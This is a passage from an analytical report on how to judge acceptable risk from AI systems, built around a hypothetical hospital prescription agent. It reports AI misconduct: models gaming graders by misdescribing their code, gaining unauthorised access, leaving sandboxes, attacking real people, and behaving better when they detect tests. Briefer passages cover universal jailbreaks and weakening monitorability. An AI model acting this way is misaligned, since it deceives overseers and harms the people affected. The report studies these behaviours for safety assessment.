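The normal rate comes from two earlier Claude models, whose scores rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. Progress had since sped up to 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the normal rate and well below the threshold of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross that threshold.

Outsiders can easily repeat the calculation, which is an advantage over "substantially accelerating", the phrase in Google DeepMind's threshold. But it measures a gain that happened before the new model could help with research, and it doesn't show that AI caused the gain. The factor of five also comes from what companies had already agreed to. Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's version because it is the less demanding of the two, so every company could accept it. This threshold could stop companies from undercutting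 one another, but it isn't an estimate of how much acceleration is safe.

### Measure 4.1 of the EU code

The EU's voluntary code makes capability thresholds a formal duty. Measure 4.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, and may also include the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. A company may use other criteria only where tiers are unsuitable, and never for the four risks the code names.

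At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If a company has three tiers and its new model reaches the third, it has to define a fourth. This prevents a company from running out of commitments as its models improve. The company must also forecast when it will pass the highest tier its models have reached. But the rule doesn't make any tier a final limit, since a company can keep adding tiers above its latest model.

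The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and for safeguards that users might get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

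This is fairly close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, which was to rely mainly on capability thresholds and give an argument connecting them to acceptable risk. The code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be purely qualitative, such as "moderate", so a company can comply without stating a numerical limit. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it.

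### Whether companies state how much risk they accept

The safety organisation SaferAI checked what companies had actually written. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On whether a company defines its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, only three scored above 10%:

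| Company | Score on risk tolerance | Overall score | Harm that it describes as severe or unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 21% | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud |
| OpenAI | 16% | 33% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 13% | 16% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack |

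All three describe how bad the harm would be, but no company combines this with a probability. Without one, xAI's figure of 100 deaths applies equally to a model with a 1-in-10 chance of causing them and a model with a 1-in-10-million chance. Legislators in California and New York also leave out a probability. According to Anterola and colleagues, both states define catastrophic risk by its severity, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

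Stelling and colleagues also found that no company shows in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get around them. Koessler and colleagues had hoped risk thresholds would support both steps.

The scores need some caution. They measure written commitments, not practice, and they cover Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten to require regular reports on absolute risk. Several people behind the assessment also helped write the framework that supplied its criteria, and some contributed to *Risk Tiers*, so companies were bound to lose marks for taking a different approach. But anyone can confirm without the scores that the probabilities are missing, by reading the companies' frameworks.

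### The shared fault and the thresholds

Suppose the company behind the hospital's agent tests it against typical capability thresholds. The agent can't run a cyberattack from start to finish or help a novice make a pathogen, and it doesn't speed up AI research. It crosses none of the thresholds, so the company has no duty to add safeguards, even though the shared fault could kill 1,000 patients.

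If the agent ran on a more powerful model that did cross a threshold, the company would add filters against dangerous questions and protect the model's parameters from theft. Neither would prevent a corrupted drug database from producing thousands of wrong doses. The EU code wouldn't help much either. It applies to models and not to the systems that others build with them, though model developers must consider foreseeable surrounding software. Medication errors are also not among its four named risks.

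Adding a threshold for medical ability would not solve the problem. The agent might answer every dosing question correctly in a test and still fail when an update goes wrong. Its score would also be the same whether it served 200 patients or 200,000, though one fault could kill far more people in the larger group.

A fixed limit on accidents that kill 1,000 people would rule out the agent, but only if somebody had estimated the chance of the fault. Developers adopted capability thresholds largely to avoid such estimates. The hospital could instead limit something it can count, such as how many patients a new version may serve before a pharmacist has checked a sample of its renewals. If staff caught the fault in a first stage of 2,000 patients, about 10 people would die instead of 1,000. The hospital would need the same kind of limit for updates to the drug database, which could otherwise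 reach all 200,000 patients at once.

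## When AI failures differ in kind from human ones

The hospital agent's shared fault has no obvious counterpart among the staff, who mostly make mistakes one at a time. Someone who approves the agent because 3 expected deaths a year are fewer than 4 assumes that a death from a shared software fault is the same sort of failure as a death from a tired pharmacist's slip. Any comparison of rates needs that assumption. People who reject it usually accept the figures but think AI failures spread further, stay hidden longer or happen on purpose, so that a lower rate is a poor guide to future harm. Ziosi and colleagues say more generally that the most capable models bring "qualitatively novel challenges" as well as larger versions of old risks, while most standards for managing AI risk predate such models.

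### Copies that fail together

If a thousand clerks each process the same form, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about 10 of them will err, give or take 3. If a thousand copies of one model process the form instead, and they all err together 0.5% of the time, they average 5 errors. That is half as many as the clerks, but each time either none of the copies err or all thousand do.

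| | A thousand clerks | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per form | 10 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 70.5 |
| Chance of no errors at all | about 1 in 23,000 | 99.5% |
| Chance of 100 errors or more | below 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 0.5% |

For *n* workers who each err with probability *p*, the spread depends on *ρ*, the correlation between any two workers' errors:

variance = *np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

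The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Independent clerks have *ρ* = 0, and copies that always fail together have *ρ* = 1.

If each copy handles a different form, the errors mostly scatter as the clerks' errors do, and the lower error rate is an improvement. But if the forms have something in common, such as the same corrupted entry in a drug database, the copies can all fail together, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. The same problem arises when one copy checks another. Two independent clerks both get a form wrong 1 time in 10,000, but two copies both get it wrong 1 time in 200 because they make the same mistakes. So although the model errs half as often as a clerk, a double check by a second copy lets through 50 times as many errors as one by a second clerk.

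Models from different companies also share errors, so a hospital that checks one company's model with another's can still miss mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others outvoted it too often.

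Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if the weaker checker shares all of the better one's errors. When researchers read 15 open models' judgements from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second method of reading the models showed no improvement. These results also count against Chen and colleagues' use of agreement among copies, or among independent systems, as one measure of reliability in their MARIA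 framework.

Robotaxis have already had a common-cause failure on the road. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that more than a hundred of Baidu's cars froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A hundred human drivers would not all stop at once without some outside cause.

Shared faults weaken the human-performance baseline most, because people tolerate human error partly on the understanding that colleagues will catch it. The older software is a fairer comparison here, since it was also one program serving every patient and may have had undiscovered shared faults. A rival's agent is also similar in kind, though buying both agents would probably spread the risk less than the hospital hoped. Correlation doesn't change any one patient's yearly risk, so the result under MEM's basic limit stays the same. Limits on events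 that kill many people exist to address this problem. Koopman and Missy Cummings, another researcher on automated vehicles, similarly want extra permit requirements once a company's fleet of cars grows large, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Faults that an attacker can trigger

An error rate describes how often a system fails when inputs arrive at their usual frequencies. Suppose one renewal request in a million contains a combination of words that makes the agent approve a lethal dose. At 2.4 million renewals a year, the hospital would receive two or three such requests. An attacker who discovered the combination could send it a thousand times in one night, and no one could have predicted that from any amount of data on honest patients.

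People fall for tricks too, but an attacker can't try ten thousand forged letters on a pharmacist without arousing suspicion, and a letter that fools one pharmacist may not fool the next. Attackers can practise on a model in private if they can buy or download it, and whatever works on their copy will probably work on the hospital's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the institute's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but several hours is still little work for a criminal with a large target.

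This difference makes every reference point that needs a yearly rate less reliable, whether the rate is for staff, the older software, natural deaths or a fixed limit. The chance of an attack depends on who wants to harm the hospital, and that can change overnight. ALARP is less affected, because a developer can judge whether another defence is worth its cost by how much harder it makes an attack, although the developer still needs a rough idea of how many attacks to expect. A comparison with other AI models still works for attackers who don't mind which model they use, but it doesn't help the hospital, because someone who wants to harm its patients gains nothing from a weakness in another hospital's agent.

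### Errors where people would not look

Hospitals place their checks where people tend to make mistakes, such as on drugs with similar names and at the end of long shifts. A model may handle all of those cases well but fail on one that nobody checks because no pharmacist would get it wrong.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an example from programming. The author was reviewing solutions by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, and at first thought the grader was faulty, because the model's explanations looked honest. In fact the model had described numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, in ways that changed what the solution did. A reviewer of a colleague's work looks for bad reasoning and rarely checks whether a plain description matches the file. In medicine, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*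 (2026) cites a study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

The agent can make fewer errors than the staff and still leave more patients with the wrong drug if its errors fall where colleagues are less likely to catch them. Suppose the staff make 1,000 wrong renewals and their colleagues catch 90% of them, which leaves 100. If the agent makes only 500 but the same colleagues catch 60% of those, 200 remain, so twice as many patients get the wrong drug.

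When AI systems fail in different ways from people, comparisons of raw error rates become less reliable, as do tests designed for people, such as a driving test or a pharmacy exam. Capability thresholds also become less reliable if the test misses the case where the model fails. Comparisons of final harm mostly remain reliable, because a death counts the same wherever the error occurred, as long as somebody connects the death to the error. This is a reason to trust Waymo's crash record more than any list of manoeuvres its cars can perform.

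### Actions that outpace correction

The number of wrong actions before anyone steps in is roughly the speed of the work multiplied by the time it takes to notice the fault. A pharmacist who renews 100 prescriptions a day and picks up a wrong habit makes 500 bad renewals in a working week. The agent handles about 6,600 a day, so a fault that affects every renewal would produce 46,000 bad ones in seven days. To limit the total to 500, the hospital would have to notice the fault within two hours.

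Developers themselves can take much longer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. No team of people could read that many, but a model that reviews another model's transcripts may make the same errors.

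Human help can also run short when every copy of a system needs it at once. Waymo's cars sometimes ask a person to confirm what to do at a traffic light that has lost power. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and delayed cars added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis blocked others. Remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if their procedures treat each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars during an earthquake, flood or fire.

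Comparing errors per task hides all of this, because the rate per task is the same at any speed. This weakens the human-performance baseline most. It weakens the older-software baseline less, because that software was also fast. ALARP still works well, because a cap on how many renewals the agent may issue per hour costs little and directly limits the harm.

### Updates after approval

A hospital's staff changes gradually, whereas an update replaces every copy of an agent at once. Developers also change the safeguards around a model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, so most of the difference may be harmless requests that the old filters blocked by mistake.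 Even so, a customer who approved Fable 5.1 approved it with different filters.

Updates also limit how much evidence of safety the hospital can accumulate. If the agent completes 600,000 renewals in three months without a fatal error, and renewals fail independently, the hospital can be 95% confident that the fatal error rate is below about 1 in 200,000. A year without a fatal error would lower this bound to 1 in 800,000, but only if the agent stayed the same. With a new version every three months, the bound stays at 1 in 200,000 unless the hospital has good reason to think that the versions behave alike.

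This weakens the evidence under every reference point, but it doesn't make any of them the wrong standard. A correction also reaches every copy as quickly as a fault does, while retraining a thousand clerks would take far longer. When Waymo published its account of the blackout, it was already sending its whole fleet an update about power cuts.

### Blame and deterrence

A pharmacist who kills a patient through carelessness can lose the right to practise, and that threat keeps others careful. The staff's 4 deaths a year occur under that pressure. A model has no licence to lose, so any deterrence has to work on the companies that build and run it.

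The response to a failure differs too. A hospital can dismiss one pharmacist, but when a fault may be in every copy of an AI system, regulators have a reason to stop them all. After the failure in Wuhan, China suspended new licences for cars that can drive without a human in set conditions. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the suspension also covered Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's competitors. Companies that face such suspensions have a strong incentive to prevent accidents, and perhaps also to leave small ones unreported.

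Of these differences, who is to blame probably matters least for the choice of reference point, since a patient's death is just as bad whoever is at fault. It mainly affects whether a low failure rate will stay low. ALARP is the best way to address this because it puts a continuing duty on a company to reduce risk, whereas a numerical limit by itself gives nobody a reason to do better than the limit.

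### When a model recognises a test

The hospital can only compare failure rates it has measured, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. People may too, since a pharmacist who knows an examiner is watching will take extra care. But newer models recognise tests better than older ones, so the gap between failure rates in tests and in use changes from one version to the next.

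Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied whether signs of being tested change how open models behave. On average, 35 models complied with 18% of harmful requests, but with about 13% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. Many of these models seemed to be reacting to the format of a test, however, and even the best detector did only modestly better than chance once the researchers controlled for format. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*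 (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wondered whether it was in a safety evaluation but was rarely certain.

There is also some direct evidence that recognising a test can make a model look safer. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training cut covert rule-breaking from around 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also showed that awareness of being tested lowered the rate, so part of that fall may not carry over to real use.

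In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

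A month earlier, Anthropic had released test results for successive Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, and about as rarely as Opus 5.5. It also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 may have left the sandbox less often than Mythos 5 because of better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a simulated attack.

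A small experiment by peralice shows how much this could distort a comparison with a predecessor. It measured how often two models took a forbidden shortcut in an environment built to tempt them, with and without a line telling them that they were in a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

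The line lowered Fable 5.1's rate by 4 points and Fable 5.2's by 27. A tester whose environment was obviously a test would therefore have reported twice the improvement. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures cover a single environment. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without the line, in which case even the 23-point improvement measured without it is an overestimate. But the result undermines one of the main arguments for GAMAB, that measurement errors cancel when engineers compare two systems, because they cancel only if they are the same size for both.

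According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a model's awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, which readers would need to correct the safety results.

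Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident at the UK institute in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

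Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes replaying the openings of real past conversations and letting the new model write the next response. The hospital could do this with old renewals, but it would have to reconstruct the drug database and patient records as they stood at the time. Agents that use such tools are the hardest case for the method. Test format can also affect measured safety, even when the model does not suspect a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found differences of 5 to 20 percentage points between formats.

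Test awareness undermines a comparison most when both figures come from tests, as they usually do when developers compare a model with its predecessor or a competitor. It also undermines capability thresholds, since a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. If the hospital compares the agent's test results with the older software's record in use, only the agent's figure is distorted, probably in its favour. Records of harm in real use are the safest basis for any of the reference points, but they are available only after deployment.

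### People also fail together

Defenders of the human comparison can reply that real clerks don't make errors independently. Pharmacists attend the same courses, follow the same guidelines and look up doses in the same database, so one misprint can mislead all of them. Even a small correlation of *ρ* = 0.1 raises the standard deviation for the thousand clerks from 3 errors to about 32. Two clerks who check each other would then both fail about 1 time in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

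Models still seem to be considerably more alike than people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of three leading models and found an average correlation of 0.77, while it puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

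Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. These figures come from forecasting rather than pharmacy, but the reply looks partly right. Models and people differ in the degree to which they share failures, and the hospital could in principle measure this for both its staff and its agent. The reply doesn't work for speed, or for attackers who can rehearse in private.

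### One scale for unlike harms

Another reply is that a rate comparison can count some deaths more heavily than others. Chen and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of risk with weights and reporting how much the conclusion depends on the choices made. In the hospital case, an ordinary death counts as 1 and a death in a mass accident counts as *w*. The agent then scores 2 + *w*, and the staff score 4 if all their deaths are ordinary. The agent does better than the staff if *w* is below 2, and better than its rival if *w* is below 1.5. It does better than the older software only if *w* is below 0.5, which would mean that a death matters less because others die at the same time.

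Two people who argue about whether the agent's failures are "different in kind" may only disagree about whether *w* is 1 or 3. One can reasonably argue for 1 because each death is the same loss to a family, or for 3 because a thousand deaths at once could overwhelm the hospital and destroy trust in it. But the weight doesn't help if nobody knows how likely an attack is, because it only multiplies a guess.

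### No worse on any hazard

A stricter rule, like the strictest reading of GAME, would require the agent to do no worse than the staff on each hazard separately. The agent meets this rule for ordinary errors, with 2 deaths against the staff's 4. It fails on the shared fault if the staff have no such fault, however many lives it saves elsewhere.

The result depends on how the hospital divides up the hazards. If it lists "software fault that affects every patient", the agent fails automatically, because human staff don't have that hazard. If it lists "wrong dose because of bad drug information", the staff have that hazard too, and the hospital has to find out who handles it better. A long list also makes the rule nearly impossible to pass. If two systems were equally safe on ten hazards and chance decided which one looked better on each, the new system would look better on all ten about once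 in a thousand comparisons. The hospital would have to allow a margin for error on each hazard, and a developer would want wide margins.

For a hazard with no human counterpart, the rule in effect sets a limit of zero. The hospital could instead set a fixed limit above zero for such hazards and keep comparing the agent with staff on everything else. If it used the British limit for dangerous cargo, the agent would meet the standard for ordinary errors, but its shared fault would still be ten times as likely as that limit allows.

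## Whether catastrophic risks can be compared at all

The British limit for dangerous cargo covers accidents of one size, 1,000 deaths, but most hazardous systems can have accidents of many sizes. To compare accidents of every size with a limit, engineers draw an F-N curve, which plots the expected yearly frequency of events that kill *N* or more people. Both axes are normally logarithmic, so that accidents with 10 deaths and 10,000 deaths fit on the same page.

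### A limit line from Canvey Island

HSE derived its limit for such curves from a decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. Under the resulting general criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to AI is questionable.

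To judge accidents of other sizes, engineers extend the criterion into a line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form, in which the yearly frequency *F* of events killing *N* or more people must satisfy

*F* ≤ *C* ÷ *N*^*α*

*C* sets the height of the line and *α* sets its steepness. When *α* = 1, the line has a slope of −1 on the graph, and an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Frequency times deaths is then the same at every point on the line, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*. When *α* = 2, that same accident must be a hundred times as rare. TU Delft calls this stricter requirement risk averse and attributes it to the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths at once.

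HSE's criterion gives *C* = 50/5,000 = 0.01 for the first slope and 50²/5,000 = 0.5 for the second. Each of the hospital agent's ordinary errors kills one patient, and its shared fault kills 1,000.

| Deaths (*N* or more) | Agent's yearly frequency | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

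The agent exceeds HSE's criterion fivefold even without extending it. At 1,000 deaths, it exceeds the line with slope −1 by a factor of 100 and the steeper line by a factor of 2,000. The steeper line in effect counts each death in a 1,000-death accident as 1,000 ordinary deaths, far more than the weights of 1 to 3 that seemed reasonable for the hospital. The line with slope −1 shouldn't be extended downwards, because it would allow only one fatal accident a century (top row), and the hospital's staff, with 4 deaths a year, would fail it too.

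Even in Britain, the criterion is not a strict ban. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, states a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. HSE asks operators to take cheap measures voluntarily and expects larger improvements when they replace old plant.

### What is wrong with the line

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Applying the line with slope −1 to some hypothetical industrial plants shows how this can happen.

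Plant A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a yearly chance of 1.1 in 10,000. The limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000, so the plant fails. Its expected deaths are 0.011 a year. Plant B lies exactly on the line for every accident size up to 1,000 deaths, so it passes. But its expected deaths are

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 a year

The regulator would therefore close plant A and keep plant B, which kills nearly seven times as many people on average. This happens because the test uses only the worst point on a plant's curve, not the risk along the rest of it.

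The inconsistency appears when risks are added together. Plant C has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 10 people, which is exactly the limit for an accident of that size. Plant D has a 0.9-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, which is 10% below the limit for that size, so C looks worse. Both plants then install the same new tank, which adds a 0.5-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. This puts D 40% over its limit and C only 0.5% over, so D now looks worse, although both plants made the same change.

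Evans and Verlander would replace the line with the rule of minimising "expected disutility", the average harm from accidents. A regulator who dislikes mass accidents can still give them extra weight, as long as the weights are the same for every plant. This rule is better when the average is known, but for catastrophes the average may be the hardest number to find.

### Too little data, and averages that don't settle

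A system would need about 15,000 years without an accident for its record alone to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets HSE's criterion. Chemical engineers can instead estimate a plant's risk by combining failure records for its valves, pumps and tanks. Nobody has comparable records for the parts of a neural network, and no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe from which to estimate a rate.

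Analysts could instead count small AI accidents and extrapolate to large ones. This works if accident sizes cluster around a typical value, as people's heights do, but works badly if the sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large accidents are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) says the damage per cyberattack likely has such a tail, with rare catastrophes contributing substantially to expected harm.

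A power law shows the problem. Suppose every accident kills at least one person, and the chance that it kills more than *x* people is

1 ÷ *x*^*a*

A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* is greater than 1, the average number of deaths per accident is *a* ÷ (*a* − 1). If *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because larger accidents become rare too slowly to offset their size. Real accidents can't kill more people than exist, so the last column caps deaths at 8 billion.

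| *a* | Average deaths per accident, no cap | Average with a cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | infinite | 24 |
| 0.5 | infinite | about 179,000 |

The cap makes every average finite, but the averages are still hard to measure. With *a* = 1.1 and no cap, half of the average comes from accidents that kill more than 1,000 people, and only about 1 accident in 2,000 is that large. A regulator with records of a hundred accidents would typically calculate an average of about 5 deaths, less than half the true figure, and would see no sign of the error in the data. With *a* = 0.5, the average depends mostly on the cap. If the cap were 80 million instead of 8 billion, the average would fall to about 18,000.

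An F-N curve avoids part of this problem. The chance that an accident kills more than 1,000 people is a definite number even when the average death toll is infinite, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling* notes that decision-makers may prefer this kind of figure to an expected loss. So the line that Evans and Verlander criticise has one advantage over their alternative. But someone still has to estimate the far end of the curve, where there are no observations.

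### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Where there is no record, a low probability has to come from an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

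P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than extremely bad luck.

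A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of the safety arguments for the RHIC particle collider had about 30 steps. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far larger than the argument's estimate of the risk. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument ignored survivorship bias. The corrected estimate was still very low, but nobody had known in advance that it would be. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the basic physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

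Very small stated probabilities carry little information. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. The calculation may be right, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

In the hospital, suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers' analysis of the shared fault is badly wrong, in which case the fault's true yearly chance is 1 in 20. This adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 2,000 to whatever they report. Their present estimate of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 1.5 in 1,000. If they redesigned the system and reported one in a million, the real figure would be about 1 in 2,000, roughly 500 times as high. Better engineering couldn't lower the risk much below that unless the hospital also had more reason to trust the analysis.

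Ord and colleagues accept that when an ordinary probability is uncertain, the risk could as easily be lower than reported as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. The correction matters little for a risk that is already large. If experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, for example, errors in their reasoning could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower. The formula therefore mainly weakens companies' claims that a risk is extremely low, without strengthening other people's claims that it is high.

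Ord and colleagues address the worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

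Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The LHC's safety study of black holes used three such arguments. The first was that black holes should evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case natural ones made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. The third was that if they didn't keep a charge either, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. An AI developer could likewise argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, that its safeguards would stop misuse, and that monitoring would catch the rest. But if the model can tell when it is being tested, all three arguments could fail together.

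### Losses that nobody can make good

Safety rules usually improve after accidents. The American nuclear regulator wrote its safety goals after Three Mile Island, and air crash investigations make later flights safer. If a system can cause human extinction, a regulator can't set a provisional limit and tighten it after the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to do so.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel in which some respondents expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and bring protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Others disagreed. If the first group is right, regulators can learn from AI accidents as they did from plane crashes. Early warnings seem plausible for cyberattacks, where criminals start small, but less plausible for a model that hides its intentions until it has a good chance of success.

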